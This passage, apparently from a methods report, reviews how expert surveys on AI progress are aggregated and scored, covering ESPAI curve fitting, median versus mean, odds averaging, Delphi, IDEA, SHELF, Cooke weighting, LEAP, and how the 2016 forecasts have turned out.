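Adamczewski prefers log loss, which for each point is

log loss = −[*p* ln F(*t*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − F(*t*))]

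This penalty grows without limit as the curve approaches 0% or 100%. Suppose again that the respondent said 90%. Under squared error, the penalty for a curve that gives 99.98% is about four times the penalty for one that gives 95%. Under log loss, the extra penalty over a perfect fit is about 27 times as large for the 99.98% curve as for the 95% curve, which steers the program away from the 99.98% curve much more strongly.

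He also fitted "flexible" distributions, whose curves pass exactly through all three points. They come from commercial software he developed, but he published the fitted curves so that others could check the analysis. He tried other standard families too, including the Weibull distribution.

None of this changed the aggregate much. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why, but suggests that most of the original fits were acceptable. That is plausible, because even if 15% of the curves were 10 points too high at the same date, the average would be only 1.5 points too high. The poor fits matter for studying individual respondents, but they are not a good reason to distrust the 2047 date.

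### Mean or median

Replacing the mean with the median has a much larger effect. In the table for Ana, Ben and Cleo, Ana's probability is the median at every date. The median is lower than the mean at 10 years and higher at 50. It reaches 90% in about 50 years, while the mean takes more than 130.

In all six of the 2023 milestones Adamczewski plotted, including HLMI and FAOL, the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it, so the median forecast looks more confident.

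The mean can hide disagreement, as it does in the FAOL answers. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the curves give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones, which pull up the mean. For 2080 and 2100, the curves form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The published forecast of a 50% chance by 2116 is therefore mostly an average of people who are nearly sure FAOL will happen by then and people who are nearly sure it won't, rather than a shared view that the odds are even.

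Both methods have a reasonable interpretation. The mean is the probability you would hold if you were going to pick one respondent at random and believe her. The median is the middle respondent's probability, regardless of how far the others are from it. If 40% of respondents give a milestone a 90% chance by some date and the other 60% give it 1%, the mean is about 37% and the median is 1%. A government planning for early arrival would want to know that 40% of respondents think it likely.

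The mean also has a known flaw. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting that an average of well-calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated. Suppose two well-calibrated forecasters have different evidence and both say 80%. Their combined evidence may justify a higher probability, but the average is still 80%. When forecasters are overconfident, averaging helps somewhat because it produces a wider forecast than their individual ranges, which are too narrow. Experts in AI surveys are probably overconfident, which is a modest argument for using the mean.

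Adamczewski uses the median but says his confidence that it is an improvement is "very low". He chose it because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities at each date or dates at each probability. He thinks this is probably a theorem but hadn't written down a proof. At least for an odd number of people, the basic argument is that the median probability for 2050 is at least 50% exactly when most people's curves have reached 50% by then. That is also exactly when the median of their 50% dates is 2050 or earlier.

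The mean doesn't have this property. The average of the years that Ana, Ben and Cleo gave for 50% is about 42, not 20. Averaging years also fails when somebody answers "never", which the 2023 analysis coded as 100 million years. If a fourth person gave that answer, the average wait would be 25 million years. Averaging the probabilities would give a more sensible result, reaching 50% after about 50 years instead of 20, although the average could never rise much above 75%.

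### Averaging odds

Forecasting researchers often recommend a different average, the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds of all *N* people together, takes the *N*th root, and converts the result back to a probability.

Adamczewski illustrates it with two pairs of forecasts.

| Forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
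|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

For the first pair, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9. Their product is 1/891, its square root is about 0.0335, and the probability is 0.0335/1.0335, or 3.2%. If the first forecast drops tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary mean barely changes, while the geometric mean falls by about two thirds.

This method is attractive if the person who said 0.1% meant something different from 1%. That is doubtful for many very small answers about AI, and in those cases the method gives the most influence to the least careful answers.

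The method doesn't work in ESPAI. A probability of 0% has odds of zero, and anything multiplied by zero is zero, so a single 0% answer would set the group's forecast to 0% whatever the other respondents said. A single 100% would set it to 100%, and with one of each the result is undefined. Many respondents do answer 0% or 100%, and for nearly every year many of the fitted curves are also so close to 0% or 100% that the computer rounds them to it. Adamczewski notes that this rounding introduces a bias, because computers can store a number as small as 10⁻¹⁸ but round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. An extremely confident "yes" therefore becomes certainty sooner than an equally confident "no".

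An analyst can still use the method by winsorising, which means replacing the most extreme values with less extreme ones. But the result then depends on the replacement values. If one person says 0% and another says 10%, changing the 0% to 1% gives a group forecast of 3.2%, while changing it to 0.1% gives 1.0%. Adamczewski therefore rejects winsorised odds for a headline figure.

He did use them to show how the ordinary mean treats extreme probabilities. For HLMI and FAOL, the mean of probabilities roughly matches the geometric mean of odds after every probability below 10% is raised to 10% and every one above 90% is lowered to 90%. The ordinary mean therefore in effect discards a lot of information from a survey that asks half its respondents for their 10% and 90% dates.

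### One curve for HLMI and FAOL

Whether to merge the two broadest milestones affects the 50% date more than any other choice. Adamczewski pools the answers to both questions and takes the median of the curves. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI as about FAOL, so he resamples the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. Without that step, FAOL would supply about 31% of the pool and the date would be earlier.

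| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

All the dates in the table are Adamczewski's. His HLMI date agrees with the journal paper, but his FAOL date doesn't. Grace and colleagues give 2116, which Adamczewski quotes in his text, but his own table has 2110. He doesn't explain the difference. A small mismatch isn't surprising, because he wrote new software for the reanalysis to replace notebooks that had to be run by hand in an undocumented order. The mismatch also matters little. On his figures, the FAOL curve rises by 30 percentage points in the 59 years before 2110 and then takes 733 years to rise by another 30, so six years near the middle correspond to three points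 at most. The journal paper also gives two FAOL dates for 2016, 2136 in the text and 2138 in an appendix table.

The merged row changes several things at once, but we can separate their effects using the table and his notes. He says that his methods and the original ones give very similar 50% dates for each question on its own, so nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073 must come from adding the FAOL answers. The 80% date moves earlier, from 2110 to 2103. Adding the FAOL answers should have made it later, since that question produces later forecasts, so the use of the median must have caused the shift.

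The merged forecast therefore looks more certain than either forecast it replaces. Its probability rises from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with 79 years for HLMI and 792 for FAOL. Pooling two groups whose forecasts are decades apart should increase the apparent uncertainty, but taking the median hides the increase. Adamczewski shows the spread, which the three dates alone do not, by shading the middle half of the individual curves on his graph. That middle half runs from a 1% to a 60% chance for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

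He argues for merging partly because the two questions describe almost the same event, and partly because of how people use the results. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven of them reported a date for HLMI or FAOL: six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is tiny, but if the six had each picked a date by tossing a coin, they would all have picked HLMI only one time in 64. The survey paper's abstract contains both dates, so printing them together evidently doesn't stop readers from citing only one.

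The case against merging the two forecasts is that nobody was asked the merged question. If researchers understand "every task" to mean something easier than replacing whole occupations, 2073 is a forecast of neither event. If both questions describe the same event but one wording misleads researchers, the merged date keeps part of the error. The equal weighting is also a convention and isn't based on evidence that the two questions are equally good.

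On balance, the merged curve is a better headline than the HLMI date alone, which leaves out an answer that points to a very different future. It shouldn't replace the separate curves, which Adamczewski agrees should remain available. He also suggests summarizing the survey with two points instead of a single year, such as "unlikely (20%)" by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103, which is useful advice for any of the curves.

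### Three kinds of spread

Graphs usually show a group forecast with a band or bar around it. The band or bar may represent sampling error, individual respondents' uncertainty, or disagreement among respondents.

Sampling error is how much the average would differ if the organisers had reached different people from the same population. The ESPAI graphs show it as a 95% confidence band around the mean curve. The analysts calculate the band by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample from the respondents, with repeats allowed, and averaging each one. With 1,714 people answering about HLMI, the band has to be narrow. Even if half said 0% and half said 100%, the margin of error on the mean would be only about 2.4 percentage points.

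A narrow band therefore does not show that respondents agree. Grace and colleagues warn that the band for HLMI is thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample grew, not because respondents' predictions converged. The number of answers rose from 461 to 1,714, which by itself would cut the width roughly in half. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

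Uncertainty within a person and disagreement between people are harder to separate, because the mean curve combines them. Suppose one researcher is certain that a milestone will arrive in exactly 10 years, and another is certain that it will take exactly 50. Their average curve jumps to 50% at year 10 and to 100% at year 50. Two researchers who each give 10 years and 50 years a 50% chance produce the same curve. At least one of the first pair is badly wrong, so it would be worth finding out why they disagree, whereas the second pair share the same uncertainty.

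A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, separates the two:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's mean forecasts

Two experts might predict what share of working hours AI will assist. One expects 10% and the other 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of their variances is 100, and the variance of their means is also 100 because each mean is 10 points from the midpoint. The experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement each account for half of the total variance.

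LEAP's experts gave 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for many quantities. The organisers fitted a distribution to each person's answers and pooled the distributions. Across all such questions in the first three surveys, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes 49% of the variance to individual forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between them. Among the public, individual uncertainty accounted for 37%.

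| LEAP question, for 2030 | Within experts | Between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US working hours assisted by generative AI | 53% | 47% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles | 53% | 47% |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs from AI-discovered drugs | 41% | 59% |

In the question about working hours, readers could easily confuse disagreement among experts with each expert's own uncertainty. The middle half of the experts' median forecasts ran from 9% to 30%, which shows how much they disagreed. The typical expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, which shows how uncertain that expert was. The two ranges are nearly identical only by coincidence. Pooling all the experts' distributions gives a third range, 7.3% to 34.6%, which includes both disagreement and uncertainty and is wider than either of the other two.

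Economists who forecast the whole economy disagreed much less. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of quantities such as economic growth, both unconditionally and assuming rapid AI progress, meaning that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents also gave the probability of that scenario. The researchers could then divide the variance into four parts.

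| Source of variance among economists | GDP growth, 2030 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy, for a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy, for a given pace | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement makes up about 16% of the variance for economic growth in 2030, compared with about half in LEAP. One likely reason is that the survey displayed the long published record of economic growth next to the question, so all the economists started from similar numbers. Karger and colleagues suggest that their forecasters may have relied too heavily on that record. Sales of AI-discovered drugs have no comparable record. The time horizon also matters. For labor force participation, disagreement rises from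 about 12% of the variance in 2030 to 40% in 2050, when past figures are a weaker guide.

The bottom two rows are surprisingly small, which suggests that economists disagree far more about what powerful AI would do to the economy than about whether it is coming. But two economists who both picture "rapid progress" may be imagining quite different AI systems, and the calculation counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think its effect is limited, because respondents' written explanations mostly described similar technology.

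Nobody has published such a split for ESPAI's dates, and the formula wouldn't work well on them because one answer of 100 million years would dominate the result. AI Impacts has published the raw answers, which allow a cruder comparison using ratios. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 90% chance within 50, a factor of ten. Across respondents, the time until a 50% chance ranged from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 years at the 85th, a factor of about seven. The median respondent's uncertainty was therefore similar in size to the disagreement between respondents, much as in LEAP.

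For FAOL, by contrast, respondents seem fairly sure of their own dates but disagree widely with one another. The median answers for 10% and 90% were 40 and 100 years, a factor of 2.5, while the 50% dates ranged from 20 to 200 years, a factor of ten.

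## Procedures that add feedback, discussion or weighting

ESPAI's respondents never see one another's answers. If one of them misreads a question or forgets an important fact, nobody tells her, and the analysts average her curve with the rest. More elaborate procedures let experts correct themselves, or give more weight to those who have estimated similar things well. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) review three established procedures (IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's classical model) in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, and know of no experiment large enough to show which works best.

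### The Delphi method

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. The organiser sends each expert the same questions separately, asking for reasons as well as answers, and then sends everyone a summary without names. The experts revise their answers, and the process repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most senior or most talkative expert, and the feedback passes on facts that only some of them knew.

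In the trial that Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but by the end the largest was only about twice the smallest. The trial showed that the procedure produces agreement, but not whether it makes estimates more accurate, because nobody knew the true number. People may move towards the middle of a group because the others have good reasons or because they dislike standing out.

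For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI specialists in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 types of risk, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Between rounds, the specialists saw histograms of the group's answers and anonymous comments from other participants. Of the 272 specialists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

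After feedback, the specialists still differed sharply on how much probability to give to catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues describe such disagreements as ones that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves". Their article gives the final ratings but not how much anyone's ratings changed between rounds. The survey software filled in each person's previous answers, which saved time but made keeping those answers the easiest option.

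One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems. The written comments also showed that some people had rated harm to AI systems for this risk, while others had rated harm to humans. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts. ESPAI's analysts mostly have only three numbers from each person, so they would have had no way to notice such a difference in interpretation.

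### IDEA

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified form of Delphi. Each expert first studies the question alone and answers in the four-step format that Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and then her confidence in the range.

Asking each expert for the limits of her range first is meant to stop her from settling on a best guess and adding a small margin on either side. The organiser rescales all the ranges to the same confidence level and shows them to the group without names. A facilitator then leads a discussion. Afterwards, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the organiser averages the second estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, so the experts don't have to agree.

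The format suits questions about quantities better than questions about the probability of an event. "How many years until a robot can fold laundry?" has a true answer that can fall inside or outside a range. But the probability of HLMI by 2050 expresses uncertainty about a single event, so it is unclear what it would mean for the true probability to lie between 20% and 60%. Hanea and colleagues still recommend asking for limits on such questions, because doing so may make the expert think harder about her best guess. They recommend using only the best guess in the analysis, and admit that hardly anyone has tested whether asking for limits helps.

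Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tried the procedure on 14 future measurements at Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish at one reef. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups, which held discussions by email over ten days. The exercise took about five weeks, and 58 people completed the second round.

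Some corrections were simple. One participant changed an answer of 60 on the starfish question to 0.6. Another realised they had placed the reef near the wrong town and lowered their estimate to 4. The true value was 0.14. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and both improved in the second round. The facilitator had also clarified two ambiguous questions between rounds, so some of the improvement may have come from better questions rather than from discussion.

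Murray, Papadatos and colleagues used IDEA in a two-hour online workshop about AI and cybercrime (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 2025). They told cybersecurity specialists that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. The specialists then estimated the group's chance if it had a language model that could solve a particular hacking exercise but nothing harder. For each of five exercises, they had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

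The discussion seems to have corrected at least one misunderstanding. For the easiest exercise, one specialist first answered 75%, far above everyone else, and then 30% in the second round. Murray and colleagues also discarded all the answers of two other people, because conversations after the workshop showed they had misread the question. Because of those exclusions and some early departures, only five people, from two separate groups, gave usable answers for the fourth exercise.

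| Group | First estimates | Estimates after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought the members of each group closer together, but the difference between the groups' averages grew from about 18 percentage points to 25. Group A had reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B had reasoned that real attacks are messier than the exercises, which were tidy puzzles. An organiser who had run only group B would have seen every member agree on 33% and might have thought the estimate was reliable. Five people are too few to show how often this happens, but the result is a good reason to run several groups and publish the differences between them.

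Later AI studies used the same procedure on a larger scale. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a ransomware model for which each expert had to make 50 estimates, whereas published advice on IDEA suggests about 20 questions a day. Each estimate required four numbers, so each expert had to give 200 numbers in a single round, plus written reasons. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes taking the median of the first estimates to limit the effect of outliers.

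### SHELF

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the experts work together to produce one probability curve. Each expert first makes private judgements, usually of the plausible limits, the median and the quartiles. A facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers, shows the group all the curves, and asks the experts to explain the differences. The group then tries to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This lets an expert accept the group's curve without giving up her own opinion. If the group can't agree, the facilitator can average the remaining views.

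In SHELF, the facilitator tells the experts what the fitted curve implies, for example that it leaves a 5% chance of the milestone coming after 2200, and changes the curve if they don't believe that. ESPAI respondents don't get to check whether their fitted curves match their beliefs. A survey website could provide part of this check automatically by drawing the curve as each respondent types.

There is little evidence for the group stage. Hanea and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which the agreed judgement of three experts was better than each one's first estimate, and they believe this study was the first to score SHELF's results. Requiring agreement also hides divided opinion. An agreed curve for full automation of labor, for example, would not have shown the two opposing clusters in the 2023 answers.

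### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke's method involves no discussion. It gives more weight to experts who do well on a test, because the usual signs of expertise are poor guides to good judgement. Hanea and colleagues report that research has found no correlation between the quality of experts' judgements about uncertain facts and their credentials or recommendations from peers.

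The test consists of seed questions from the experts' own field, with answers that the organiser knows, or will soon know, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives the values that she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, the true answers should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

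Let *p* be these expected shares, *s* the shares observed over *N* seed questions, and ln the natural logarithm. The mismatch is

mismatch = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

which is zero when the shares agree. Her calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2*N* times the mismatch. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly through bad luck.

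An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores information. For each seed question, let *r* be the share of the whole range of plausible values that each of her four intervals covers. Then

information = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*)

averaged over the questions. Narrow ranges score higher. Her weight is calibration times information, and the organiser can set it to zero if her calibration falls below a cutoff.

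Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions about test scores between 0 and 100. To keep the arithmetic short, assume each expert repeats their own ranges in every question.

| | Dana | Emil | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% values | 20, 40, 60 | 35, 40, 45 | 38, 40, 42 |
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
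| Information | 0.56 | 1.76 | 2.58 |
| Share of the total weight | 71.6% | 27.7% | 0.7% |

For Dana, the observed shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The mismatch is 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. A chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89 83% of the time.

If Dana, Emil and Fay then give a milestone a 30%, 60% and 95% chance of arriving by 2035, the weighted forecast is about 39%, while the plain average is 62%. Calibration mostly determines the weights here. Fay's information score is almost five times Dana's, but her calibration score is hundreds of times lower. Luck can also matter a lot with only ten questions. Emil's 90% ranges missed just two more answers than Dana's, which cut his calibration score from 0.83 to 0.10.

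Hanea and colleagues cite an analysis of 63 professional studies with 322 experts, in which weighted forecasts were usually better calibrated and more informative than equally weighted ones. But testing the weights on the same seed questions used to calculate them makes weighting look too good. Cross-validation avoids this by calculating the weights from some of the seed questions and scoring the weighted forecasts on the others.

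Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 for 33 studies. Weighting beat equal weights in 32 of them when they used the same questions to set the weights and test them, and in 26 under cross-validation. Weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than equally weighted ones on the unseen questions, but they scored higher overall because the score multiplied calibration by information, which is higher for narrower ranges, and their ranges were much narrower. In 2008, Robert Clemen had left out one seed question at a time and found that weighting had no consistent advantage. Cooke considers that test biased against weighting.

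This trade-off may not be worthwhile for AI milestones, because experts' ranges are already known to be too narrow. Good seed questions would also be hard to find, because they should require the same kind of thinking as the real question. An organiser could ask about next year's benchmark scores or AI investment, but nobody has a track record of predicting when machines will do every job.

Weighting forecasters by accuracy might barely change the forecast, even with a good test of accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) cites an analysis of an earlier tournament that found no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their long-term beliefs. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters expect much the same future, giving the accurate ones more weight barely changes the average. Similarly, LEAP's organisers split 832 members of the public into two groups by their accuracy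 on 24 earlier questions. The groups were statistically indistinguishable on half of 68 forecasts about AI. On the rest, the more accurate group expected less progress only slightly more often than it expected more. The AI studies by Saeri and Murray and their colleagues used plain averages.

### Training forecasters

Organisers can also try to improve experts' forecasts by training them first. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock that competed in a forecasting tournament for the American intelligence services from 2011 to 2015. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to training that took less than an hour. The training taught them to start with the outside view by finding a comparison class and its base rate, then adjust for the details of the case. It also covered averaging several estimates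 and learning from mistakes.

Over four years, the trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of the untrained ones. A 10% improvement would take a score from 0.20 to 0.18. For an event that happens, that is about the difference between forecasting 55% and 58%. The gain is small, but the training is cheap and the researchers found the gain every year. They couldn't tell which parts of the training produced it.

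The tournament asked about events such as elections and treaties, most of which were months away and had many precedents. HLMI has no precedents, so the main lesson of the training would be hard to apply. Training could help more with narrow tasks, where a forecaster can look up how long earlier programs took to go from weak to expert performance. Hanea and colleagues note that most structured procedures recommend training, but that apart from some studies of undergraduates, nobody has formally shown that it works in these procedures.

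### The persuasion tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues tested whether people who disagree about AI would converge if they had months to argue and a reason to listen. They recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and updated their forecasts.

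The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay for accuracy on extinction, so they used several kinds of reward. They scored short-term questions against events and gave prizes for persuasive written arguments. For long-term questions, they also asked participants to predict the other forecasters' answers and rewarded those who came closest. The idea is that if the others are careful and you can't consult them, the best way to guess their answers is to think carefully yourself. But as with any question settled by opinion, a participant who thinks the others are wrong is still rewarded for predicting their answers.

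Participants exchanged millions of words, but their views hardly converged. They disagreed most about extinction caused by AI, where the experts' median probability was still about eight times the superforecasters' at the end. The contrast with the reef study makes sense because people there had put a reef in the wrong place or typed the wrong number, and a colleague or a map could correct them. A superforecaster and an AI expert may know the same facts and still disagree on whether earlier technologies are a good guide to AI. Later work by the same researchers found that debate doesn't easily resolve disagreements about extreme outcomes but can identify nearer-term events on which the two sides make different predictions.

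### How LEAP works

LEAP's organisers learned from the tournament and left out teams and debate. Each panelist answers alone, once per wave, and has to complete all or nearly all the questions. Waves come roughly every month and contain five or six questions each. In the first three waves, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public completed at least one survey. The organisers plan to continue for at least three years and to repeat many questions from the second year on, to see how each person's views change.

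Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 per survey. Panelists can also win prizes for accuracy, under scoring rules that reward honest answers, and for the quality of their written reasons. Human and AI judges score the reasons using criteria that the organisers keep secret so that participants cannot tailor their writing to the criteria. By the end of the third wave, participants had written 1.7 million words, including more than 600,000 from experts and superforecasters.

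Most questions come with detailed rules for deciding the outcome. These rules didn't prevent the mistake about the share of panelists who would pick "rapid progress", and the organisers dropped another question, on AI use in schools, because so many people misunderstood it. Asking people for their reasons makes such problems easier to find, but only after they have answered.

LEAP also shows respondents past figures, which encourages the outside view but can mislead them if the figures are wrong. Before predicting what share of Americans' working time generative AI would assist in 2030, panelists read that the share was 2%. A later version of the same source gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and the organisers now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The experts' median forecast of 18% was nine times the figure they had seen but only about four times the revised one. Some would probably have given higher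 forecasts if they had seen 4.1%.

The organisers said in 2025 that they had tested how the answer form's default settings and the order of the options affected responses, and promised to publish the results. They also planned experiments on the wording and order of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which summarises the ninth wave, reports no framing tests. It does report the same panel's answers under different scenarios. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Such answers help separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about its effects.

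### What an AI survey could gain

| Study | Procedure | Participants | Time required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | one questionnaire | 2,778 | about 15 minutes |
| LEAP | repeated surveys | 339 experts | median of 44 minutes per wave |
| Saeri and colleagues | Delphi | 272, of whom 214 finished | three surveys in three months |
| Hemming and colleagues | IDEA by email | 76, of whom 58 finished | about five weeks |
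| Murray and colleagues | IDEA workshop | 5 with usable answers throughout | two hours |

How much a smaller sample matters depends on the aim. Hanea and colleagues report that five to twelve people are enough for a fairly stable average, and that adding more helps little. A small group may therefore be enough for a best estimate of a quantity, but ESPAI is also a survey of opinion, which needs a larger sample. If half of ten randomly chosen researchers expect HLMI by 2047, the margin of error on that share is about 31 percentage points. Running IDEA with all 2,778 ESPAI respondents would take roughly 280 groups of ten, each with a facilitator. LEAP's fees for 339 experts would total almost $680,000 a year if all completed every wave, compared with about $100,000 for ESPAI's rewards in 2023.

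Some researchers hope to avoid this cost by replacing panelists with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists several attempts, including one in which the models' ratings of future scenarios correlated moderately with people's but had a positive bias. A panel of models can't measure what AI researchers believe, however well it forecasts.

Feedback would help most with misread questions. In a second round, the ESPAI respondents who gave lower probabilities for later dates could notice that their answers looked strange and correct them. Much of this needs no discussion, since a website can point out a falling probability immediately. It could also show a respondent her dates for HLMI and full automation of labor side by side and ask whether she meant to put the second later.

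None of these procedures fixes participation bias, and those that require more effort from participants may make it worse. Of the 4,013 experts on LEAP's expanded lists, the organisers count 280 as participants, or 7%, about half of ESPAI's response rate. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Giving their answers less weight to correct for this made no meaningful difference to the results, which suggests that their over-representation did little to skew them. However, weighting can't correct for differences in opinions that nobody recorded.

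The choice of panel may matter more than the procedure. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if so, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031, which implies about 16% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance that a single type of risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, though its threshold for deaths was 1 million. The figures aren't fully comparable, since the Delphi figure is a mean and its definition of catastrophe included severe damage to such things as democracy. But Saeri and colleagues accept that their specialists may be unusually worried, because some had nominated themselves and all rated risks in their own areas, and three rounds of feedback from similar people would not correct that.

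Organisers can use different procedures for different respondents. ESPAI could keep its large questionnaire and then pay 100 randomly chosen respondents to go through IDEA in ten separate groups. If the groups' dates for HLMI and full automation of labor moved closer together after they discussed the two definitions, misunderstanding would be the likely cause of the seventy-year gap. If the dates stayed apart, the researchers would probably take the definitions to mean different things. And if the ten groups reached ten different answers, the organisers would know not to trust the agreement within any one group.

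## How the forecasts have turned out

Many of the dates researchers gave in the 2016 ESPAI have now passed, and several people have compared them with what happened. Those forecasts looked accurate in early 2023. Forecasts in later surveys were mostly too late, by a few years for language tasks and by almost three decades for one mathematics task.

### Scoring before every date has passed

There are two ways to score a survey forecast. The simpler way is to compare the year by which the forecast gave a milestone a 50% chance of arriving with the year it arrived. The other is to pick a date, read off the forecast probability that each milestone would arrive by then, decide which ones did, and calculate a Brier score.

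Comparing forecast dates with arrival dates too soon can mislead, because an early arrival counts as an error immediately, while a late one counts only after its forecast date has passed. Suppose a panel gives each of four milestones an even chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and they arrive in 2026, 2028, 2033 and 2036. A review in 2029 would find two early arrivals and no late ones, even though half of the milestones would turn out to be late.

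| Scored at the end of | Early | Late | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2029 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2031 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Two milestones came earlier than the panel forecast and two came later, so its forecasts showed no consistent bias toward early or late dates. But anyone who scored them in 2027 or 2029 would have concluded that the panel was too cautious.

Comparing probabilities avoids this problem. If the panel had given each milestone a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, it would have expected one to arrive by then, and one did.

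Counting only the milestones whose forecast dates have passed, as some scorers do to be fair, can create the opposite bias. The panel expected these milestones soonest, so they include many whose difficulty it underestimated.

### The 2016 tasks

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, compared the probabilities given for the survey's 32 narrow tasks with what happened. The definition of "feasible" allows a lab a year to do the task, so Levermore took the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey and checked whether anyone had publicly done each task by February 2023, a year later. He judged that 10 tasks had been done, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. The median answers implied about nine.

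Those answers had a Brier score of 0.19. Levermore also rescored them as if the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times as soon. Either change worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27, so the researchers had the overall pace about right.

The researchers were less accurate about which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that AI would achieve 10 of the 32 tasks could have answered 31% for each and scored 0.21, almost as good as the researchers' 0.19. Levermore's method slightly understated their accuracy, because he mostly rounded their probabilities down instead of fitting curves. When he shuffled the forecasts randomly among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers had some idea of the order, though he tried only one shuffle.

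The match between nine expected tasks and ten achieved ones is also partly due to timing. Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that judges credited five new tasks to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. If Levermore had scored the survey a month before the release, he would probably have counted about half as many successes, and the researchers would have looked too optimistic.

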